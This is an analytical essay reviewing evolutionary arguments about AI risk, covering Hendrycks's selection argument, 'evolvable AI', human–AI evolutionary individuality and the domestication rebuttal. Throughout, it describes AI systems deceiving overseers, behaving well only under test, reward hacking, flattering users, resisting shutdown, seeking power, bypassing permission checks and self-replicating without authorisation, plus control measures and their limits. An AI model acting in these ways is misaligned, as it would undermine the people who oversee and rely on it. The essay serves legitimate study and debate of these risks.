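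That condition may not hold. An agent that mistakes a 20% chance for a 5% chance loses $100,000 on average every time it takes the shortcut. The example is also about money, but selection depends on how many copies are made of each agent. The company pays the fine, and its managers may face prosecution, so some companies will pay more for an agent that reliably stays within the law. That would give the law-abiding agent more copies, even though it has fewer options.

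*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, answers part of this objection. It argues that businesses gain an edge over principled competitors if they steal trade secrets or deceive regulators when doing so is lucrative and hard to detect. This is plausible, but the survey has no figures on how often such opportunities arise or how often offenders get away with it. Better detection would shrink the advantage, but it would also favour agents whose offences are harder to detect, much as the tests in Avida favoured programs that copied themselves quickly but halted when tested.

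### The traits Hendrycks expects

Hendrycks compares the traits he expects in successful AI agents to eyes and teeth, which evolved separately in many kinds of animal. Some of these traits, such as usefulness, are desirable, but an agent that only appears useful can spread too. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be right. When the judges are mistaken, they reward answers that repeat their mistake, which can produce flattery and comfortable falsehoods. This is one of his better-supported expectations because it doesn't depend on the AI having ambition or foresight. The sorting program that returned an empty list similarly passed its tests without sorting anything.

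Resistance to shutdown could also spread without anyone intending it. Hendrycks imagines one agent that a company can easily switch off and another that it has woven into its daily operations. Companies will tend to keep the second, because it is harder to remove. An agent could also argue that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or become so charming that its users object to losing it. It might imitate a dead relative or cry "ouch", whether or not it felt anything.

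But agents that are hard to remove don't necessarily spread more than those that are easy to remove. Suppose 90% of the entrenched agents survive each year and only 70% of the removable ones do. The removable agents can still leave more copies if they gain enough new customers to more than make up the difference of 20 percentage points. They might, because buyers who found one system expensive to remove may want the next to be easier to remove.

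Hendrycks also expects successful agents to seek power. An agent with more money, computers and influence can achieve more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it. It could also pressure people into keeping it. Yet he writes in an appendix that selfishness doesn't entail power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may lose to one that spends them on making other agents, and an agent may sacrifice itself for its copies. He notes that elephants evolved to be smaller and less powerful in places without predators. Whether selection favors power-seeking therefore depends on circumstances that his general argument doesn't specify.

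His definition of selfishness also covers very different kinds of harm. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless counts as selfish, and so does one that helps people build systems they understand less well. Selfish AI in this sense is already common, as one would expect of any labour-saving technology. The claim that selection favours AI that deceives its overseers is much stronger, and evidence of automation does little to support it.

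In the extreme case Hendrycks describes, AIs can edit their own values. Those that keep caring about beauty, pleasure or friendship put effort into things that don't help them spread, so they lose to AIs that value only their own spread, which he calls "fitness maximizers". Competition could favour this goal even if no agent started out with it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar outcome in his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined human minds that ran on computers, could be copied and edited, and competed for work. Minds that gave up leisure and play would get more done. If consciousness itself contributed nothing to productivity, competition might remove that too, leaving a technically very complex world with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom worried that the descendants of people would lose what makes life worth living, while Hendrycks worries that commercial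 and military agents will displace people. Both trace the danger to competition that nobody controls, and Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only global coordination could prevent the outcome he feared.

### Whether people really do the selecting

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that people have only nominal influence over which AIs get built, in answer to the objection that they can refuse to build selfish ones. Its examples are AI companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to make money. In 2019, needing capital to keep up with richer rivals, it adopted a structure that let investors earn limited profits. Employees who cared strongly about safety later left and founded Anthropic, which then decided that it also had to sell products.

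These examples show that competition can change what a company does even when its staff have other priorities. They are weaker evidence about how competition shapes the AI systems themselves. A company under commercial pressure may rush its testing, but it also has reasons to remove an agent that deceives its customers. Which pressure is greater depends on markets, and the history of two companies is too little evidence to determine it.

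Hendrycks gives a more radical reply in his appendix. He counts it as natural selection when a person picks an AI because it is more competitive. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. The first premise then becomes almost true by definition, but the second loses some of its support. His examples of natural selection producing selfishness are lions that kill other males' cubs, cuckoos that leave their eggs with other birds, and flukes that drive infected ants up blades of grass for cattle to eat, and no person chose which of these animals would breed. *The selfish machine*, a reply by critics, accepts that AI meets the three conditions but rejects the step to selfishness.

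Hendrycks also expects people to lose the control they have. In his hypothetical story, managers check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. They give agents broader goals, bank accounts and authority to hire and fire. Companies that won't do this lose business to those that will. Eventually, AI systems design and choose the next AI systems, and people's preferences have little effect on which ones spread.

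AI agents that win more freedom weaken the checks on them, which in turn favours agents that seek even more. This feedback makes the argument considerably stronger, but the scenario is a forecast, which Hendrycks labels speculative. Until its later stages, people still decide how much authority to hand over, and a serious accident could lead them to take some back.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

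Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that share food and worker ants that never breed. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points out that human networks of cooperation extend well beyond relatives, and that reciprocity and reputation help explain why. Hendrycks therefore has to show why similar mechanisms wouldn't make AI systems cooperate with people.

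Direct reciprocity means returning favours. If a helper loses *c* by helping, and the other party will return a favour worth *b* with probability *w*, then helping benefits the helper on average when w × b is greater than c. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because those who help others attract help from third parties. Hendrycks thinks that both fail once AI systems are far more capable than people. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to give them. He also estimates that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, so one second of our deliberation would feel to it like eleven days. Waiting for people would increase *c*, while *b* would shrink.

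At present, *b* is very large because people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to run, so AI systems depend on them for nearly every copy. Even a far more capable party can gain from trade if its time is scarce, since it can leave the less valuable work to others. That gain could disappear if AI systems could cheaply make enough copies of themselves to do all the work. In his slides, Hendrycks accepts that commerce encourages cooperation between unrelated parties but expects it to become less valuable to AI. He is probably right that reciprocity offers no permanent protection, but his argument leaves open how long that protection will last.

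Kin selection favours help for relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, as *Evolution of Cooperation* states it, is that selection favours altruism when

r > c / b

Here *r* is relatedness, *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. For full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. AI systems share so little inherited information with people that almost no sacrifice they made for us would satisfy the rule.

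He adds that AI systems would be closely related to one another and might favour their own kind. Two exact copies could have a relatedness of one, so selection would favour helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. However, relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more similar two individuals are than the population average. If every competing agent runs on the same model, sharing its weights gives no agent a special reason to help another. A lack of kinship with people also would not by itself make AI systems hostile to them, since it only removes one reason to help.

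Group selection can favour individuals that make sacrifices for their group if cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because groups made up only of AIs could outperform mixed groups. He says that adding people to a group of advanced AIs would be like adding toddlers to a jury. Competition between groups can also make them more vicious towards each other, as it does among chimpanzees. But the groups that now compete are companies and states, which contain both people and AI systems. Hendrycks asserts that AIs would do better on their own, but he doesn't explain how groups of AIs would first acquire property and computers.

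Hendrycks leaves out network reciprocity, which belongs to the same framework. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* lists it among five mechanisms described by Martin Nowak. In network reciprocity, clusters of cooperators do better than defectors because they mostly meet one another. Neighbours mattered in this way when Jha and colleagues made energy scarce and uneven in their experiments. Network reciprocity might help people if AI systems continue to work mainly alongside them, but it would favour cooperation that leaves people out if AI systems came to deal mostly with one another, as Hendrycks predicts.

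Hendrycks argues that three things must be true for more intelligent AIs to also be more moral, as some people hope. Reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for people when AIs apply them, and the AIs must act on them. If each has a 70% chance of being true and the chances are independent, there is only about a 34% chance that all three are true. He gives examples of how the second could fail. An AI that aimed to maximise total happiness might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or deceive people but give little weight to whether their lives went well.

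This is a good reason not to rely on moral progress in machines, but it doesn't establish that AI systems will lack moral restraint, particularly if developers train them to have it. The other mechanisms leave a similar gap. Even if AI systems have no evolved reason to help us, Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that they benefit from harming us. He expects them to benefit where people slow them down or use resources the systems could use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares the result to someone clearing an ant colony from a lawn without hating ants.

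### Countermeasures and their limits

Hendrycks doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, safeguards inside AI systems, and institutions that restrain them from outside. He admits that each has flaws and recommends using them together, so that some can catch failures that others miss.

Selection can weaken this kind of layered defence. If three independent checks each catch 90% of harmful variants, only one harmful variant in a thousand gets past all three. But if that variant passed because of an inherited trait, the same checks will catch few of its descendants. Layers work best if people keep changing the checks or watch how agents behave after release.

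The objectives are the rewards that shape an AI in training. Hendrycks illustrates how they go wrong with a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in. An AI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets instead of finishing the race, because this scored more points even though the boat crashed and caught fire. He suggests a simulated "moral parliament" to keep an AI from pursuing one value to an extreme. If people gave utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct, and two other moral theories 30% each, delegates in those proportions would bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

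He concedes that no objective can select against all deception. Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road, and an AI that could recognise a test might similarly behave well until release. He argues that human societies have punished aggressive and deceitful people for thousands of generations without eliminating those traits, partly because such people restrain themselves when they risk getting caught. This is one of the best-supported parts of his case, and Avida showed that the problem can arise even if AI systems are less cunning than he fears.

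The internal safeguards are meant to catch what behavioural tests miss. Researchers could compare what an AI reports with what it internally represents as true. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines possible actions and blocks immoral ones, or use other AI systems to search a network for signs of dangerous plans. Hendrycks warns that an honest AI could still mislead people if it had deceived itself into believing that its plan was safe. He also admits that neural networks may be too complex to inspect reliably.

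Hendrycks also wants institutions, because even well-behaved agents can produce bad results together. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which residents who want only a modest share of neighbours like themselves end up in sharply segregated districts. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, band together to stop any one of them from seizing power. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described human groups uniting against would-be tyrants.

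A Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members united against people. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on people to spread, somewhat as algae depend on the corals that shelter them. He acknowledges that this dependence would be artificial, since AI systems could work more efficiently without people, and that selection might eventually produce AI systems that escape it.

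He also calls for regulation before accidents happen. His model is American commercial aviation, where officials must approve new aircraft and deaths fell by 95% over twenty years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that companies should document their training data and that governments might eventually run a joint project for general-purpose AI, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN.

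For the longer term, Hendrycks recommends withholding legal rights from AI systems for several decades and not building any that can suffer, because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous ones. He emphasizes cooperation between companies and between countries most, as a way to reduce competition. Companies can gain an advantage by skipping safety work unless safety rules bind every competitor, including those in other countries. He admits that the cooperation this requires would be unprecedented.

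## The view that AI could soon evolve outside human control

Hendrycks counts commercial competition between AI systems as natural selection that is already under way. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), however, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI may soon pass from evolution that people direct to evolution that nobody directs. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist.

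They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect such systems to grow out of current work on generative AI, agents and robots. Developers have a motive to build them because evolutionary search often works better than deliberate design when a problem has too many possible solutions to try one by one. Steels calls it inevitable that AI development will draw on evolution in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

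### Breeders and ecosystems

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Promptbreeder is one of the paper's examples of a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control the copying. Promptbreeder keeps a population of prompts, has a language model reword them, scores each one on questions the researchers picked, and copies the prompts that score best.

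Tierra is one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody decides what gets copied. However, Tierra's programs could not leave the simulated computer.

Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. They consider the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of these. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether that version can do anything useful or interesting. The agents get better at coding tasks and at rewriting themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks, which are made up of software bugs and programming challenges, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring.

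The disagreement is easier to judge if one asks separately where the variation comes from, what determines which variants leave copies, and what does the copying.

| System | Source of variation | What decides which variants leave copies | What does the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | A language model rewords prompts | Scores on questions that researchers picked | The researchers' program |
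| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model rewrites agents | Mostly scores on coding benchmarks that researchers picked | The researchers' program |
| Avida | Random errors | Copying speed, plus processor time as a reward for set tasks | The evolving programs |
| Tierra | Random errors | Access to memory and processor time | The evolving programs |

Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its designers let a language model write new versions but kept control of the scoring and copying. Müller and colleagues fear a combination not found in any system in the table, in which a language model produces the variation and programs survive and copy themselves as in Tierra.

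Avida fits neither scenario neatly, which makes the distinction hard to apply in law. Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful, but argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle with it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's capabilities.

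### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

An AI system's successors can inherit what it learned, unlike a blacksmith's children, who do not inherit the muscles he built up at the forge. This is possible because a developer can train a model further and then copy the result. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares retraining AI models to the theory of Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought organisms passed on traits acquired during life.

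In the Price equation, gains that agents learn and pass on to their copies belong to the term for changes between original and copy. Suppose selection alone raises the share of tasks a population of agents completes by one percentage point per generation. If each agent also gains two points by learning as it works, and its copies keep what it learned, the average rises by three points. The copies also keep anything else the agents learned, including habits that nobody checked.

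AI systems can also take in finished parts from unrelated systems. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that evolved in a different lineage. Animals mostly have to wait for the right mutation in their own line. If ten useful mutations arise in ten separate lines of an organism that reproduces without sex, one line eventually displaces the others and nine of the mutations vanish, unless they happen again. A developer can combine ten useful features from separate AI systems, through methods such as reusing public code, merging models, and adding adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. However, merging usually requires models with the same architecture, and an adapter works only with the kind of model it was trained on.

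The remaining advantage is that AI systems can vary by design. Most random changes to a program break it, whereas a language model can propose changes that are likely to work. If one random change in a million is an improvement, and one in twenty of a language model's proposals is, then finding an improvement takes an average of a million random trials or twenty designed ones. Each designed trial takes far more computation than a trial in Tierra, because a language model has to write the new version and somebody has to test it. But designed changes still find improvements with less computation overall unless each trial takes 50,000 times as much.

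Brooks reports that Müller and colleagues go as far as suggesting that a language model might predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them and build it in. Natural selection has never operated with this kind of foresight. However, a system that did this would be pursuing its own spread, and the other two mechanisms, acquired traits and borrowed parts, don't lead to that. They make evolution faster in whatever direction selection already favours.

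They also make correction faster. A developer who finds a fault can repair it once and pass the repair to every later version, which a cattle breeder could not do. So the speed is dangerous mainly in the ecosystem scenario, where nobody can distribute the repair.

### Evolvability and human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task. Müller and colleagues call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry shares their doubts about the focus on AGI, though he disagrees with them about most things.

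A program needs more than the ability to copy itself with variation to cross this threshold. Tierra's ancestor had that ability from the start, and given equal processor time, its descendants mostly got shorter. Experiments by Cicala and colleagues better illustrate what crossing it involves. Selection could improve copying and problem-solving together only once a compact replicator left room for both. Nobody has worked out where the equivalent point lies for AI agents.

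The argument that danger could come before AGI rests on biology. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. Variants that happened to affect their hosts this way left more copies, so the virus didn't need to understand its hosts. Tierra's parasites had even less machinery and still exploited other programs.

These examples show that a simple replicator can exploit a complex victim, but not that it can threaten the victim's existence. Rabies has never endangered humanity as a whole. The virus also evolved its methods among mammals over a very long time, and a newly escaped AI program would have no such history.

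The HUN-REN press release therefore adds that people and AI systems draw on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" take what people need to survive. The speed of repeated doubling gives this argument some support. A program that occupied a millionth of the world's computers and doubled every month would fill all of them in twenty months. But every replicator stops doubling when it runs into rivals or defences, and Tierra's parasites declined whenever their hosts became scarce. The argument needs a reason why an AI replicator would keep winning against the owners of the computers and power stations, and intelligence is the obvious candidate. So the size of the threat still depends to some extent on intelligence, even if the threat can arise without it.

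### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues reject the comparison between breeding AI and breeding plants and animals, which people have done for thousands of years without losing control. Breeders wanted thicker coats, more milk or bigger ears of corn, none of which helps an organism escape its breeder, whereas AI developers want cognitive ability. People control animals largely because they are smarter than the animals, so breeding AI for intelligence reduces that advantage. The science blog The NESS (2026) notes that people have never bred an animal smarter than themselves.

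This is an argument about correlated traits, and a small calculation shows what it assumes. Measure capability and controllability in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Suppose that a version of an AI system one standard deviation more capable than average leaves 20% more copies. If the correlation between capability and controllability is −0.3, and copying is faithful, average controllability changes each generation by

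0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06

standard deviations. After twenty generations at that rate it has fallen by 1.2, and the average system is harder to control than about 88% of the original population. Nobody selected for this.

If the correlation between capability and ease of control were +0.3, the same pressure would make the systems easier to control, so the outcome depends on the correlation's sign. Some breeding history suggests that it is positive, since a clever sheepdog is easier to direct than a dull one. Similarly, an AI model that understands its instructions better can also follow them better. But the correlation could become negative as systems improve, because added capability might make a system harder to direct once it can evade its overseers. Observations of weaker systems would then lead people to overestimate how easy stronger ones are to control.

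Even if capability and controllability are negatively correlated, developers could select for both. In the example, giving each additional standard deviation of controllability a 6% advantage would exactly cancel the loss of 0.06. Capability would then rise by 0.182 per generation instead of 0.2, or about 9% less. That seems a small loss, provided that developers can measure controllability. If their tests have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual controllability, they would need to select twice as strongly.

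In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) expect breeding to fail at measurement. They argue that people will have to judge complex evolved systems by their behaviour, because nobody will be able to predict what the systems would do by examining their internal workings. Behavioural tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a catastrophic error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If it did a million tasks a day, it could then make as many as 3,000 such errors daily. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million tests without such an error, and each new version would have to be tested again.

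The same reply describes a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An agent that asks permission before each of forty steps is easy to control but saves its user little work. An agent that asks once is more useful, so people will probably run more copies of it. Müller and colleagues do not say how steep this trade-off is. The trade-off is still a better reason than intelligence alone to expect a negative correlation, because it applies even to systems that cannot outwit anyone.

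### Whether the comparison with chess holds for agents

Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. In his view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance arises only if somebody programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, so intelligence alone doesn't create one.

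Chess programs are extremely good at planning moves, yet they show no sign of resisting their users. This is good evidence that skill at planning moves is not enough to make a machine resist the people who use it.

The chess record provides little evidence about the correlation, though, because controllability hardly varies among chess programs. A chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. No move can copy the program, change its settings or persuade its owner to leave it running. In the calculation above, if all versions are equally controllable, the correlated change is zero however strongly people select for skill. The chess record would therefore look the same whether or not intelligence undermined control in systems that had a chance to escape it.

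AI agents have opportunities to escape human control because they run code, send messages and use passwords, and some of these actions affect whether people can stop or correct them. The skills that make agents valuable overlap with those that would help them evade control. Breeding agents to find security flaws also makes them better at finding flaws in the software that confines them, and breeding them to finish long projects without help makes them better at working around obstacles, including permission checks. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to copy themselves without authorisation. They add that evolution did not produce this ability, but no chess program could have it.

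Chess programs and agents are also tested differently. A chess program is tested by playing chess, which is also what people use it for, so it cannot do well in tests and badly in use. Agents are tested on tasks that only resemble their work. In Avida, such a difference was enough for selection to favour programs that behaved one way under test and another way elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would follow general-purpose models as they become more capable. Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment and that newer models score better on tests of it. If so, capability and measured controllability have risen together so far, which counts against Müller and colleagues. The test scores are weaker evidence about real controllability, because developers retrain models that fail such tests.

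So the comparison fails for agents, but that doesn't prove the opposite. Boudry's point that ability does not imply motive still stands against the claim that clever machines will want power. Müller and colleagues don't need that claim, because their argument works if agents that are harder to correct leave more copies, whatever the agents want.

### Major transitions in evolution

Müller and colleagues call the possible takeover by evolvable AI a new "major transition". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which set out eight such events. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* lists several of them: replicating molecules came together inside primitive cells, separate replicators joined into chromosomes, and DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information. Complex cells and sexual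 reproduction came later.

*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains that in many of these transitions, things that used to reproduce separately begin to interact very closely, until they form a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. These wholes then form a population of their own and evolve. For example, almost no cell in an animal's body leaves descendants except through the animal. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that each transition could easily have failed to happen and that there may never be another, and their theory does not imply that a transition to AI is due.

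Szathmáry warns in the HUN-REN press release of a transition in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". If AI replaced people, no separate entities would have combined into a larger one, and the event would resemble an extinction through competition. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) suggests how this could still be called a transition. It distinguishes transitions that change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI that evolved on its own would clearly change how information is stored, as DNA did, but would not create a new unit that included people.

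### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other more, the two could begin to function as an integrated whole, with selection acting on the combination.

People could depend on AI without forming a new organism with it, as they already do with electricity. Rainey stresses that for a new organism to form, the combination of person and AI must itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. A permanent AI system that governed much of human life could change which people had children, but it would remain part of their environment if it did not reproduce along with them. AI systems that reproduced on their own could enter a partnership with people, as microbes have done with animals, or people could hand AI down from one generation to the next. Rainey's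 example of the second route is a society whose institutions give every child an AI system derived from those its parents used. Families whose combination of person and AI did well would leave more such combinations.

This would be very slow. If one kind of family made up 1% of the population and had 10% more children than the rest, it would take about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, to reach half of the population. The AI systems would have changed completely long before then.

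Selection could act much faster on businesses. Companies compete and differ, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were held in software. Somebody could then copy the software to a new place and recruit staff around it, creating a descendant of the original firm. At one copy a year, the same 10% advantage would take a business from 1% to half of its market in 48 years. Rainey expects such firms to hire and keep people who comply with the software's routines.

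The parts of a new individual usually lose their independence. Complex cells began when two kinds of microbe joined. One became the source of the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them. He calls the analysis speculative. The German news service idw published a more hopeful press release about his work with Hochberg. It says that past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life, and that the outcome will depend more on governments and institutions than on technology.

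The two accounts also differ in what would prevent the danger. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. Such control might stop AI from evolving on its own, but it would not stop Rainey's families and firms, because people would be making the copies.

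## The view that AI systems are domesticated, not wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think people already have that control, and that it changes what selection will produce. In *The selfish machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. But dogs meet them too, and people have bred most dogs to be meek and obedient.

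Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers a breeder choosing among puppies, to argue that AI is subject to natural selection. But he relies on blind selection, in which nobody chooses, to argue that it produces selfishness. Hendrycks ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference hardly matters for deciding whether a population evolves, but matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

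### Darwinian spaces

They describe the difference using an idea from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees, so Godfrey-Smith places them in a "Darwinian space", a graph with an axis for each feature that makes a process more Darwinian. The axes include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck, how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes a little, and whether special cells, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing.

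Wild animals score high on all of these axes, which makes them what Godfrey-Smith calls a paradigmatic case. Marginal cases score low on at least one. Slime moulds, for example, have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Empires grow and displace one another but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses reproduce in great numbers but don't mutate.

For AI, Boudry and Friederich consider further axes, including where variation comes from, how large the changes are and whether features pass only from parent to offspring. Based on their reasoning, wolves, dogs and AI models compare roughly as follows.

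| | Wolves | Dogs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of variation** | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Mostly deliberate changes and further training |
| **Typical size of a change** | Small | Small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| **Where features come from** | Parents | Parents | Earlier models, rivals' products and published research |
| **What decides which leave copies** | Survival and success in mating | Mostly breeders' choices | Mostly the choices of developers, customers and regulators |

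Dogs differ from wolves only in the bottom row of the table, the guidance of selection, yet that difference was enough to turn wolves into dogs. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that guidance matters more than anything else in the table.

They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers copy features freely from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. That is true of whole systems, since a model can fail while a competitor keeps using its best ideas. But a single feature has more ways to spread when developers copy from one another. A behavior that makes AI agents cheaper to run could pass between companies faster than any one company's agents could multiply.

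### Breeding for docility in a ruthless market

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. By this standard, AI models are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and gave rise to it.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that domesticated systems acquire the traits their breeders select for, and most people who develop, buy or regulate AI want it to be helpful and obedient.

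However, breeders don't always plan what they get. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, he explained both through variation, heredity and reproduction. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on foresight, so it fits methodical selection better. People who keep using whichever chatbot flatters them control which chatbots spread without planning the result.

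A hypothetical example shows how a highly competitive market can favour obedience. Two AI agents do jobs worth $10 each. The obedient agent completes 100 jobs a day. The other ignores instructions that slow it down and completes 110, but one job in fifty causes damage that costs its owner $100. The obedient agent earns $1,000 a day, while the other earns $1,100 but loses $220 to damage, leaving $880. If companies copy agents in proportion to their net earnings, and the two start out equally common, the disobedient agent's share falls from 50% to about 22% in ten generations, and stronger competition would eliminate it faster.

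The result reverses if somebody other than the owner pays for the damage, or if the owner never traces it to the agent. The disobedient agent then earns 10% more than its rival and spreads. So selection by foresighted buyers mainly protects the buyers, and only from harms they trace to the agent.

Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as historical examples of competition that did not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and governments regulate it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste.

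These examples show that competition does not have to make technology more dangerous. But crashes and reactor accidents are hard to miss and usually easy to trace to a company, and those are the conditions under which the obedient agent wins.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. But they argue that wide use also exposes AI to many kinds of testing, and they see no reason why any of that testing would favour selfishness.

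Hendrycks also points out that AI is opaque. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes. But in their own example, some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Selection by people who don't understand the mechanism may not favour selfishness in particular, but it can still produce harmful traits by accident.

### If AI systems went feral

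Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. AI systems would do the same if they copied themselves without supervision. If the copies varied, blind selection could then begin. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that after many generations of competition for computing time and money, AI systems might seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. If the systems were superintelligent, the danger to human societies would be grave.

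They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. An army that wants the ultimate soldier walls off a huge area of jungle around a robot factory, and millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners program it to build their offspring, so each generation is smarter and deadlier. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody will set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems will escape through human error.

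Domestication doesn't always prevent this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that some domesticated organisms establish themselves in nature even though domestication can leave them poorly suited to it. A reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms added that feral dogs keep much of what people bred into them and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Escaped AI systems would also start with the habits their developers gave them. Habits that didn't help the systems spread could weaken, just as efficient copying decayed in the models that Hintze bred only for skill at a game.

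Boudry and Friederich don't think escape would necessarily lead to blind evolution. A highly intelligent AI might design its own successors, and they ask why it would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". People have already taken over much of the evolution of farm animals, languages and laws, and Boudry and Friederich think greater intelligence might reduce the role of natural selection further.

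Domestication would offer people little protection if AI systems chose their own successors. Dogs are docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs, but AI systems might have no reason to want successors that are docile towards people. Several such systems could also compete with one another. Those that used their foresight to spread would then outnumber the others, so selection would continue even though every system could plan.

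*Deconfusing AI and evolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI would eventually converge on whatever helps it propagate. One reader found this persuasive for a very large system over a very long time, but objected that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable. Without a timescale, we can't tell from the argument whether to worry now.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

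Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. In July, the journal printed a letter from Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*, with their reply. Boudry shared their fear of uncontrolled evolution but called their view of how close it was "overstated".

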